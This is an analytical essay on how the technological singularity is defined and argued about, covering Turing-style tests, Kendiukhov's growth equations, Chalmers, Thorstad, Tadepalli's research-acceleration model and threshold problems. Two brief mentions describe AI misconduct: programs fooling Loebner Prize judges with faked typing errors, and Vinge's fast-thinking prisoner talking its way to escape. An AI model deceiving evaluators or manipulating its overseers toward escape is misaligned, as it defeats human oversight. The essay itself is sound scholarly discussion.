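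Ng keeps the best feature of Turing's game: the judge can ask for anything, and the candidate doesn't know the task in advance. Companies can tune a model to a published benchmark, but not to a job the judge hasn't invented yet. Hiding its speed or making deliberate mistakes also wouldn't help the machine pass. Ng notes that imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test. In his test, such errors would make the work worse.

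One successful week in a call centre would not show general ability, but Ng does not say how many jobs a machine must do to pass, or how varied they must be. Limiting the test to remote work also leaves out manual tasks. Ng would welcome a contest that every AI system failed, because he thinks exaggerated claims about AGI are misleading students and chief executives.

Other replacements keep more of the original test. In 2003, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed that the machine should imitate an expert in a field such as chemistry, so that it could no longer avoid a question by answering "I never could write poetry". Block considered asking judges whether a candidate is as intelligent as an average person, instead of whether it is human. He rejected the idea because it defines intelligence by judges' opinions of intelligence, and the judges could still be prejudiced against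 a machine's style. French doubted that any test would be adequate without a theory of intelligence that covers abilities such as learning new concepts and adapting old ones.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither?

On the weak reading, the criterion is neither necessary nor sufficient for human-level intelligence. GPT-4.5 passed as human even though it could not do much of what skilled people do, and a machine that could do all of it could still fail because it answered too fast.

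Passing under the strong reading comes much closer to showing that a machine matches human intelligence. With unlimited time, a judge could teach the candidate an unfamiliar game, set it a month's work or ask it to learn a trade from books. The candidate could not decline every such task, because some people do write poetry and prove theorems, and a machine that never did would differ from people over enough conversations. A machine that met this standard would have to match at least the human abilities that people can show by typing. It might still lack understanding, if Searle is right, and it might be unable to do physical tasks such as cooking.

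Even so, the strong reading is not necessary for an intelligence explosion. To meet it, a machine must match people's weaknesses and habits as well as their strengths, and only the strengths matter for the explosion. Machines could be better than people at designing machines for years before one met the strong reading, and possibly none ever would.

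## What do the weak and strong definitions of the singularity claim?

Definitions of the singularity claim that machines match people, that machines exceed people, or that machine intelligence grows ever faster because machines improve it, which is called an intelligence explosion. The indistinguishability criterion is a claim that machines match people. Writers who sort the other definitions into "weak" and "strong" disagree about where to divide them.

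### Matching, exceeding and running away

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) defines a weak singularity as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong singularity as machine intelligence approaching infinity in a finite time. These definitions are unrelated to the weak and strong readings of the indistinguishability criterion, which differ in how hard the judges try to tell machines from people. A machine that only equalled human intelligence would not meet even the weak definition.

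Kendiukhov's weak singularity concerns the level of machine intelligence, while the strong one concerns its growth. Machines could surpass people while improving at a steady or even slowing pace, and nothing dramatic would have to follow. They could also improve exponentially and still take centuries to catch up if they started far enough behind.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three senses of "singularity" in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. The loose sense covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, even if it involves no intelligent machines. The strict sense requires speed and intelligence to go to infinity. Chalmers prefers a moderate sense, Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not it approaches infinity. He also names three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+"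 is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind, weak and strong. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast. Vinge argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to an escape. Strong superhumanity is a better mind, which speed alone doesn't produce. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog.

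| Term | What has to happen | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's AI | A machine is at least as intelligent as an average person | Matching |
| Vinge's weak superhumanity | A human-equivalent mind runs much faster | Exceeding, in speed only |
| Kendiukhov's weak singularity | Machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence | Exceeding |
| Vinge's strong superhumanity | A mind thinks better than people do, as well as faster | Exceeding |
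| Chalmers's moderate sense | Each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one | Running away |
| Chalmers's strict sense, Kendiukhov's strong singularity | Intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time | Running away to infinity |

### Kendiukhov's route to infinity

Kendiukhov's model assumes that the speed at which AI improves depends on the intelligence of whoever does the engineering. Let A be the intelligence of AI and I the intelligence of people, which stays fixed. While people do the engineering,

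dA/dt = kIA

where k is a constant. Since neither k nor I changes, AI improves by the same percentage every year, like money earning compound interest. This is exponential growth.

Once A reaches I, it makes more sense for AI to do the engineering, so A replaces I in the equation:

dA/dt = kA²

Now the yearly percentage gain rises as AI improves. The rate of change of 1/A is −(dA/dt)/A², which equals −k. So 1/A falls in a straight line from 1/I at parity to zero after 1/(kI) years, when A becomes infinite.

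In the paper's example, human intelligence is 100 times that of AI in 2019, and AI improves as fast as processors, which double in speed every 18 months. That is a factor of 1.587 a year, so kI is ln 1.587, or about 0.462. AI therefore reaches human level after ln 100 / 0.462, or about 10, years. Its intelligence becomes infinite 1/0.462, or about 2.2, years later, so the total is about 12 years, ending around 2031.

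Almost all of the growth happens at the end. AI takes 13 months after parity to become twice as intelligent as people. It is a thousand times as intelligent about 19 hours before the singularity, and a million times as intelligent just over a minute before it.

A modest change to the assumption removes the infinity. Suppose the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, so that an engineer ten times as intelligent adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it by ten:

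dA/dt = kA ln A

The logarithm of A then changes at a rate of (dA/dt)/A, which is k ln A, so ln A grows exponentially. An exponential is finite at every date, so ln A is too, and therefore so is A. AI still improves faster than any ordinary exponential.

The next table gives the years from human parity to various levels under each equation. All three equations are adjusted to have the same growth rate at parity, and the logarithm uses a scale on which the AI of 2019 is 1.

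| AI compared with people | kIA | kA ln A | kA² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 times | 15.0 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| 1 million times | 29.9 | 13.8 | 2.2 |
| Infinite | never | never | 2.2 |

Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Kurzweil found the logarithmic equation more plausible because it avoids infinity. Kurzweil remarked that it was hard to explain how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge. Kurzweil, the singularity's best-known proponent, therefore doesn't expect a strong one.

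The date of infinity also depends heavily on the exponent. If AI's rate of improvement were proportional to A to the power 1.1 instead of A squared, the time between parity and infinity would be about 22 years instead of two. Nobody has measured this exponent, and Kendiukhov concedes that it can't be inferred from current growth, because any of these equations can fit the present trend with a suitable k.

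### Speed, infinity and other weak points

The example uses processor speed as a proxy for intelligence. Kendiukhov cites estimates of the brain's computing power that range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second, and uses the median of 10^19, a hundred times the speed of a leading supercomputer in 2019. The model puts parity around 2059 with the highest estimate, but with the lowest, computers would have overtaken the brain in about 2001 and become infinitely intelligent by 2004. Since this did not happen, either the lowest estimate is wrong or fast processors are not enough for intelligence. Kendiukhov accepts that equal computing power would not guarantee equal intelligence, and treats the 12-year figure as a lower bound.

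Kendiukhov recommends the strong definition because it is unambiguous. People can argue about which level of intelligence counts as a singularity, but a quantity that goes to infinity passes every level, so any other kind of singularity must have happened too. The argument works only if that quantity is intelligence. Infinitely fast processors could run the mind of Vinge's dog infinitely fast without making it more intelligent. Ord gives a more realistic example, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. This time would become infinite if the system were perfectly reliable at its job, even if it could do nothing else.

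A more basic problem with the strong definition is that physics rules the event out. Kendiukhov acknowledges this but defends infinity as an idealisation that marks an abrupt change in how a system behaves. Scientists use infinities in this way, and a model that goes wrong near the end can still describe the earlier growth well. But the definition is precise only about the part of the curve that can't happen. Ord adds that nobody can tell from growth over a limited period whether a process will ever reach infinity. If AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, growth would accelerate forever but never reach infinity.

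Real improvement also comes in steps, because people or machines must design, train and test each new system. If every step takes at least some minimum time, however short, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total improvement by that date is finite too. Ord shows that in steps of fixed length, even Kendiukhov's squared equation leads only to very rapid finite growth. To reach infinity, the steps must get shorter, approaching zero length quickly enough, as they would if the first took two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, for a total of four years. Since training and testing always take some time, Ord expects growth to accelerate, settle at a fast exponential rate once machines do all the work, and finally level off.

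Random fluctuations can also disrupt the model. When Kendiukhov added them to the squared equation, simulations that should have reached infinity after 25 periods exploded after roughly 26, 85 or 180, and some had not exploded after 200.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers's moderate sense avoids these problems because it doesn't require infinity. His argument that such a singularity will happen has three premises:

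1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". Chalmers uses "defeaters" to mean anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

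The argument for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave intelligently. Chalmers adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour to avoid a dispute with Searle and Block.

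The second premise depends on whether people build the first AI with an extendible method, meaning one that can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers observes that better sex doesn't produce cleverer babies. Brain simulation has the same limitation, since copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is much more promising because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Companies now build AI with machine learning, so this premise looks stronger than it did in 2010.

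The third premise restates Good's argument more carefully and depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be over 100 times as intelligent as the first machine's designers. If the gains instead shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence could keep increasing forever without rising more than about 21% above its starting point. Both sequences begin with a machine that designs a better machine, so we can't tell from that first success which one will follow.

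Chalmers thinks the thesis is plausible because small differences in ability can have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle, but expects that if anything prevents the singularity, it will most likely be a decision not to build the next machine.

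Chalmers shows that the argument would work with any ability that helps a machine build successors with more of that ability, provided that other important abilities improve along with it, so it doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. In his example, a machine that programs well can write a program that is better at programming, and better programmers might also be better at science. How closely abilities are linked is an open question, and Chalmers is more confident of a link to science than to happiness.

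There may also be little room for intelligence above the human level. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, defines the intelligence singularity as a series of superhuman machines, each better than its creator by a percentage that never falls, and doubts that more than a few such steps are possible. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the upper limit. His argument seems right about speed and memory, where machines are already far ahead, but it is harder to be sure about judgment or wisdom.

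### Thorstad's objections and some replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines might approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that they would then improve at an accelerating rate until they were hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. He thinks this claim is extraordinary enough to need very strong evidence, and that Chalmers provides almost none. The Turing example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through dozens of generations. Using it as evidence also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

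Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but research productivity in the industry fell by a factor of eighteen, and only a huge increase in labour and capital sustained this pace. This is also a problem for Kendiukhov's model. In that model, engineers of constant intelligence produce the growth in processor speed, but the increase in their number is left out. Without that increase, growth would have slowed.

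However, progress doesn't necessarily slow as ideas get harder to find. If each improvement in AI adds enough AI researchers, research effort can grow faster than the difficulty does. Whether this happens depends on how fast each grows, and the fact that ideas are getting harder to find shows only that difficulty is increasing.

Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This is a good objection to the view that AI will improve thousands of times over because it can write code quickly, since new systems also need chips, power and time for experiments. But the limit rises if machines learn to do part of the remaining tenth, and it becomes a hundred times if they learn to do nine-tenths of it.

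Thorstad also objects that ability grows much more slowly than computing power. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in Elo rating, the usual measure of players' strength. Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. The same progress can be described as linear or exponential, so Thorstad's objection is weaker, but so is any claim of an intelligence explosion based on a single scale.

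Thorstad's point about physical limits is the easiest to accept. He cites a 1960 model in which continued hyperbolic growth, the kind that Kendiukhov's squared equation produces, would have made the world's population infinite by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and a 2019 projection had the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Intelligence will presumably level off too, which would rule out the strong singularity. Chalmers's version could still hold if the ceiling were far above human intelligence, because that would leave room for AI++.

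Thorstad's objections therefore work best against the most extreme claims. He shows that nobody should assume that returns will stay undiminished for dozens of generations, but he doesn't try to show that machines won't exceed people, and he gives little reason to doubt that they will. A few rounds of improvement could be enough for Kendiukhov's weak singularity, even if later gains shrank.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

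By 2026, the feedback loop that Good imagined had begun, at least in part. AI companies report that AI has sped up their research. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that each company publishes different statistics and nobody knows whether these are the ones that matter. Anthropic, for example, sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each, but published only the totals.

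Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. In his model, this requires AI's capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and people would become the bottleneck if it didn't grow, as Thorstad predicts. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does with a given amount of computing power. If efficiency didn't improve, companies would have to spread a fixed amount of AI labor over more and more tasks.

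Tadepalli measures capability with data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This length doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days counting only from 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the range of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still had to do half of all research, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and a second to 8%. He attributes a little under half of the growth in task length to better software and the rest to more computing power, which his model holds fixed.

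The result for efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at leading companies grows by a factor of about 2.4. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. The model sustains acceleration only if this figure is above 2.

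The margin is so small that the uncertainty matters more than the central estimate. Tadepalli drew random values for the six inputs from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not a 49% probability of an intelligence explosion. Estimates of efficiency progress alone differ by a factor of ten, and better data on that progress would remove nearly half of the uncertainty about the outcome.

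The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, explain that if research needs both thinking and experiments, and neither can replace the other, then adding many machine researchers will lead to a shortage of computing power and the acceleration will die out. But Tadepalli's model may also underestimate the speed of progress, because it gives little weight to machines choosing research directions better than any person could.

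This is much better evidence than Chalmers had, and it answers part of Thorstad's challenge, because acceleration is still possible in the model even though it includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But it is evidence about Chalmers's moderate sense. In Tadepalli's equations, growth that keeps accelerating always reaches infinity in a finite time, and Ord's work suggests that this happens because the equations ignore how long each round of improvement takes. Altman and Clark are right that the singularity has begun if they mean that AI now helps to build AI, but nobody has shown that the process could sustain itself.

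### What would have to be added to passing as human

None of this evidence comes from conversation tests, and a successful test would not make any of the stronger claims true without further premises. Someone who wanted to argue from indistinguishable conversation to a strong singularity would need at least four:

1. Conversation reveals every important mental ability, so a machine that passes matches people.
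2. Engineers can extend the method that produced the machine, so a later machine will exceed people.
3. Each generation's gains are large enough to sustain the next generation's gains, so intelligence runs away.
4. No physical limit or minimum development time gets in the way, so intelligence becomes infinite.

The first premise is false for short tests with ordinary judges, but roughly true under the strong definition if physical skills don't count. A short test measures what Rosenbloom calls humanlike intelligence, which resembles human intelligence in form, rather than human-level intelligence, which is comparable in degree.

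The second premise can fail even if a machine passes perfectly. If an exact simulation of a person's brain were connected to a keyboard, no judge could tell its typing from a person's, so it would meet the strong reading. But by Chalmers's reasoning, this method might not lead to more intelligent machines, since simulating the brain more accurately would not by itself make the simulation more intelligent. Running it a thousand times faster would produce Vinge's weak superhumanity, but the simulation would then have to delay its answers to keep passing.

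Chalmers and Thorstad dispute the third premise, and a machine's ability to seem human does little to support it. Getting better at small talk doesn't make a machine better at building other machines that make small talk, whereas getting better at programming can help it write its successor. The fourth premise is almost certainly false.

A test also measures a machine at one moment, but whether its intelligence runs away depends on how that intelligence changes over time. In all three columns of the table of Kendiukhov's equations, AI has the same intelligence and growth rate at parity. Ten years later, it is about a hundred times as intelligent as people in the first column and more than a thousand times in the second. In the third, its intelligence becomes infinite a little over two years after parity. Even a perfect test of whether machines had matched people would give the same result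 in all three cases on the day of parity.

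## Is any such threshold well defined?

Machines can reach parity with people on a particular day only if human and machine intelligence are amounts of the same thing. If they aren't, machines might overtake people in one respect this year and in a different respect twenty years later, and no day in between would obviously count as the singularity. A threshold is also hard to define because people differ widely, an exponential curve has no special point, and a limit on prediction depends on who is predicting.

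### Is there one scale of intelligence?

Riemer and Peter (2026), two University of Sydney academics, write in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that "there is no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They note that AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent.

An overall score has to weigh abilities against one another. Suppose a machine is ten times as good as a person at mathematics but only a tenth as good at common sense. Averaging the two ratios with equal weights makes the machine about five times as intelligent as the person. Giving common sense 95% of the weight makes it only about 60% as intelligent. Multiplying the ratios makes the machine and the person equal. The machine's abilities are the same in all three cases, and nobody has shown which formula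 is correct. Some abilities may not fit into any formula. Klainerman points out in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that IQ tests don't adequately capture the ability to choose worthwhile goals or to judge when to abandon them.

However, a machine that outperformed everyone at every intellectual task would rank first under any weighting. Good required an ultraintelligent machine to surpass people in all intellectual activities, so his definition doesn't need a common scale. But under this definition, a single remaining human advantage, however trivial, would postpone the event.

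Whether growth looks explosive also depends on the scale, as the computer scientist Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If a machine scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in successive years, its intelligence seems to grow explosively. On a logarithmic scale that counts doublings, the same scores are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is steady progress.

Walsh calls this a quibble and assumes that a reasonable scale exists, but the choice of scale can matter a great deal. A program that tries every setting of n on–off switches needs 2ⁿ attempts, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more switch in the same time. A computer's speed can therefore grow exponentially while the size of the problems it solves grows only linearly. Walsh adds that some problems get harder even faster, and that no amount of speed will solve a problem for which no algorithm exists.

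### How wide is the human level?

Walsh describes human intelligence as a probability distribution rather than a point, and asks whether a machine has to exceed the average person or the smartest person ever. Suppose human ability follows a bell curve and machines improve by half a standard deviation a year. They would take about 2.6 years to get from the average person to the top 10%, another 2.1 years to reach the top 1%, and eight more to pass the best of eight billion people. The average and the best would be nearly 13 years apart, or about 15 months apart if machines improved ten times as fast.

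Vinge expected machines to pass through the human range quickly. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes his answer to the question of whether computers will ever be as smart as humans: "Yes, but only briefly". Sandberg also describes a sketch by Yudkowsky in which AI improves at a steady rate from a very low starting point. People hardly notice until it reaches the narrow human range, which it soon passes. If this is right, it doesn't matter much which human is used to define the threshold. But chess programs took about thirty years to go from their first tournament win against a person in 1967 to beating the world champion in 1997.

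Published definitions of AGI compare machines with different people on different tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which humans or how much work counts as "most", and it excludes tasks nobody pays for. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms all humans. They rate systems separately on narrow tasks and on a wide range of tasks.

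Levels are an improvement, because two people can agree on what a system does even if they disagree about which level deserves the name AGI. But someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how many a machine must do well. Suppose a machine beats 99% of skilled adults at nine-tenths of the tasks and falls below the median on the rest. It rates as Virtuoso if most tasks are enough, but below Competent if all of them are required. The result of Ng's test, which compares a machine with a skilled worker over several days, similarly depends on the number and variety of jobs. Of these thresholds, only the Metaculus ones require a machine to pass as human.

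### Why should human level be the tipping point?

Walsh sees little reason to expect something dramatic to happen once machines reach human level, though many accounts of the singularity rest on that assumption. Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are less special than they had believed, and Walsh thinks AI will probably show the same about human intelligence.

The usual reply is that people are special because only they can design new intelligence. Walsh objects that this assumes people are intelligent enough to build a machine that can start a runaway process, which is what it is supposed to prove. The writer Kevin Kelly similarly argues in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that a chimpanzee is much smarter than an ant but cannot build a mind smarter than its own. He distinguishes minds that can only imagine another kind of intelligence, minds that can build an equal,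 and minds that can build something smart enough to build something smarter still. Kelly thinks the common assumption that people have the third kind is unproven.

Walsh allows that there may be a tipping point. Another of his arguments distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving how one does it, which suggests where to look. In 2016 he noted that deep learning, the method behind then-recent advances in speech and image recognition, had not improved itself, and that every improvement had taken people hard work. That example is out of date, since AI now does part of the work of AI research, but the distinction still matters. If a tipping point exists, it probably depends on machines' skill at designing AI, which could reach the critical level well before or well after they match people in general.

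Yudkowsky (2007) describes such a tipping point by comparing an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads to k further improvements of the same size. If k is 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, including itself. If k is 0.99, the total is 100. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The threshold at k = 1 is sharp, and it does not depend on machines matching people. But k would be hard to measure, because somebody has to decide which improvements are the same size, and it could fall below 1 again as good ideas ran out.

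### Exponential curves have no special point

Walsh's other quibble is that the technological singularity is usually not a mathematical one, because many of its proponents predict only exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. An exponential curve also has the same shape everywhere. On the curve 2ᵗ, with t in years, every value is 1,024 times the value ten years earlier, so the next decade's graph is the last decade's with different numbers on the vertical axis. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* gives the example of an economy that grows by 3% a year and doubles about every 23 years, yet nobody thinks that one of those doublings must be a singularity.

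On an ordinary graph, exponential growth seems to shoot upwards near the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is. Kelly concludes that the singularity is always near. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the graph in 1800, the singularity would have seemed to be happening then. If the graph is extended by ten years, the part that looks vertical today looks flat, and the curve looks vertical at the new edge instead.

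In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agrees that the singularity is "not a discrete event" and that exponential growth is smooth, but he rejects the conclusion. His counterexample is the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, growth from 10 million to 20 million nodes was also a doubling, but it had far greater consequences.

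Kurzweil is right that equal percentage increases can have very unequal effects. However, his reply defines the threshold by the effects of growth, and the growth curve doesn't determine how large those effects have to be. The internet doubled in size ten times as it grew from 10,000 nodes to 10 million, and people might reasonably disagree about which doubling marked the point at which it began to change the world.

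### Whose horizon?

Vinge's version of the singularity is a limit on prediction, like a black hole's event horizon. Yudkowsky states the strong form of the argument with a chess example. A person would have to play as well as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. By the same reasoning, nobody can predict what a mind more intelligent than their own will do.

This makes the horizon different for each observer. A grandmaster could predict more of Deep Blue's moves than a beginner, and another computer could predict more than either. Some predictions don't need equal ability, since a beginner who can't guess any of the moves can still be confident of losing. Kurzweil similarly concedes that seeing past the horizon is difficult rather than impossible.

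A prediction horizon can also appear without any superhuman minds. Sandberg describes a model by Kay Hamacher in which supply and demand repeatedly adjust to each other and prices can become chaotic. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. Suppose an error doubles every year and a forecast becomes useless when it is off by 64%. A forecaster who starts with a 1% error can see six years ahead, while one who starts with a 0.25% error can see eight. Each forecaster has a precise horizon, but there is no single date on which the future becomes unpredictable for everyone. Sandberg adds that experts are usually poor at long-term forecasting.

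### Nine meanings, three schools and one formula

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and noted that even Vinge's 1993 essay uses several of them. The singularity could have a definite date under only some of these meanings.

| Meaning | What happens | What would fix the date |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Nothing in the curve itself |
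| Self-improving technology | Better tools speed up the making of better tools | Nothing obvious, since this is very old |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems make themselves more intelligent | The point at which the process sustains itself |
| Superintelligence | Minds smarter than people appear | An agreed scale and comparison group |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict | The forecaster's ability |
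| Phase transition | New forms of organisation replace old ones | Hindsight, most likely |
| Complexity disaster | Growing complexity leads to a crisis | The crisis |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow | The peak growth rate, clear only later |
| Infinite progress | Progress becomes infinite in a finite time | The equation, though few if any think it plausible |

Two people could use these meanings correctly and still put the singularity in different centuries. In a common model of the inflexion point, knowledge grows fastest when people know exactly half of what there is to know, so predicting its date would require knowing the total. One attempt to fit such curves to the history of physics put the midpoint in 1925, which, as Sandberg remarks, means that the singularity in physics has already passed on that definition.

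Yudkowsky divides each of his three schools (accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion) into a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claims support one another: technological progress speeds up further progress, minds better than human ones would make the future very strange, and such minds could improve themselves further. The strong claims conflict. Strong accelerating change holds that technology follows smooth curves, so people can forecast fairly precisely when inventions will arrive, but the strong event-horizon claim rules out forecasts past the arrival of superhuman minds. A strong intelligence explosion would also break the smooth curve, because progress would run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

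Yudkowsky also complains that many definitions are given without an argument. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a futurist group, defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from the definition. One could ask the same about the moment when machines become indistinguishable from people in conversation.

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, tried to find what the definitions have in common. He and his colleagues ran conference sessions on the subject in 2009 and 2010, then commissioned a book of essays by proponents and critics, with a rebuttal to each essay. Their introduction, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describes the singularity as "an event or phase" that will radically change civilisation. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concludes that all careful accounts share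 three elements:

- acceleration, meaning faster and faster growth in some quantity, such as intelligence or economic output;
- discontinuity, meaning a turning point in human history;
- superintelligence, in machines or in enhanced people.

The formula helps locate disagreements. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the next step need not be more important than earlier ones. The formula is less useful for setting a date, since Eden allows the discontinuity to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades. Eden also describes superintelligence as a level at which the usual measures of intelligence become ineffective or meaningless, which would make the threshold hard to detect.

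The formula also excludes some of the definitions on Sandberg's list. In Yudkowsky's steady-progress sketch, machines overtake people without acceleration, and the inflexion-point definition does not require superintelligence. Eden's three elements therefore describe only one family of definitions. A machine that merely passed as human would have none of these elements.

### A metric that gives 83%

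*The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) tries to replace opinions about the singularity with a formal measure. It treats AGI as the necessary threshold and lists nine abilities AGI would need, including learning, creativity, reasoning and the initiative to find interesting problems. As evidence, it uses seven AI successes, such as Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997 and a program's defeat of professional poker players in 2017.

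The researchers give each ability a starting probability of 50% because no law of nature forbids it, then apply Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability with new evidence. For the ability to combine simple kinds of intelligence into a higher one, the second success raises the probability from 50% to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The third success is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so the odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92%, and the other four successes don't change them.

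After all seven successes, the nine probabilities average 83%, and Lara and colleagues present this as the chance that AGI will come about. The theorem is sound, but the inputs are the researchers' own judgments. Two abilities, initiative and overcoming apparent contradictions, are still at 50% because the researchers had no evidence about them. Leaving these two out raises the average to 93%. Adding ten more abilities without evidence, each at 50%, would lower it to 66%.

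Taking an average is a more serious mistake. If AGI needs all nine abilities, it cannot be more likely than the least likely of them, so the probability is at most 50%. If the nine are independent, the probability is the product of their probabilities, about 14%. The same table can therefore give 14%, 83% or 93%, depending on the calculation.

The evidence is also one-sided, because the list contains only successes. Two of the seven are by closely related programs that play Go, and counting related evidence as independent overstates the certainty of the result. Even a flawless calculation would not show whether machines had crossed the threshold, because Lara and colleagues estimate the chance that AGI will arrive, not how close machines are to it. They also accept that their figure gives no date.

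In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen fits curves that reach infinity to several sets of AI data and gets a date, a Tuesday in 2034. But one of the series has only two data points, and a curve with two adjustable numbers fits any two points perfectly. Pedersen acknowledges that the measure actually heading for infinity is human attention to AI, and interprets the date as the point where the model breaks down.

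### What survives these objections?

A concept can have a vague boundary and still have clear cases. Nobody can name the minute at which day becomes night, but noon is day and midnight is night. ELIZA was clearly not a singularity, and a machine that surpassed everyone at everything and went on designing better machines clearly would be. So the vagueness of "human level" doesn't make "singularity" meaningless. But these clear cases don't help much in classifying present machines, which can solve famous mathematical problems and still make mistakes that a child wouldn't.

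People can also agree on a test in advance, as Kurzweil and Kapor did for their bet. Such a test can produce a winner even if the two sides never agree about intelligence, but it settles the dispute only among those who accept it, and it is only as important as what it measures. *Tech company singularities* proposes a threshold for companies instead of machines. A technology company reaches it when it could become a world leader in essentially any industry with about a year's effort, if its board and chief executive chose to. This threshold avoids having to measure intelligence and concerns something that would plainly matter, but it would be hard to check because a company might have the ability and never use it.

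The best reply to the mathematical objections is that an idealised singularity can mark a real change. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found that population and economic output had grown faster than exponentially for most of recorded history, along curves that would become infinite in 2052, give or take ten years. Sandberg quotes their view that singularities "are not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition". Physicists similarly treat the infinities in theories of gravity as signs that a theory has reached its limits.

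A real transition also doesn't depend on the scale used to measure it. Water freezes at the same temperature whether a thermometer shows 0 degrees Celsius or 32 degrees Fahrenheit. When a reader of his newsletter raised a similar objection, Kelly apparently agreed that such transitions are real and admitted he had confused them with an intelligence explosion.

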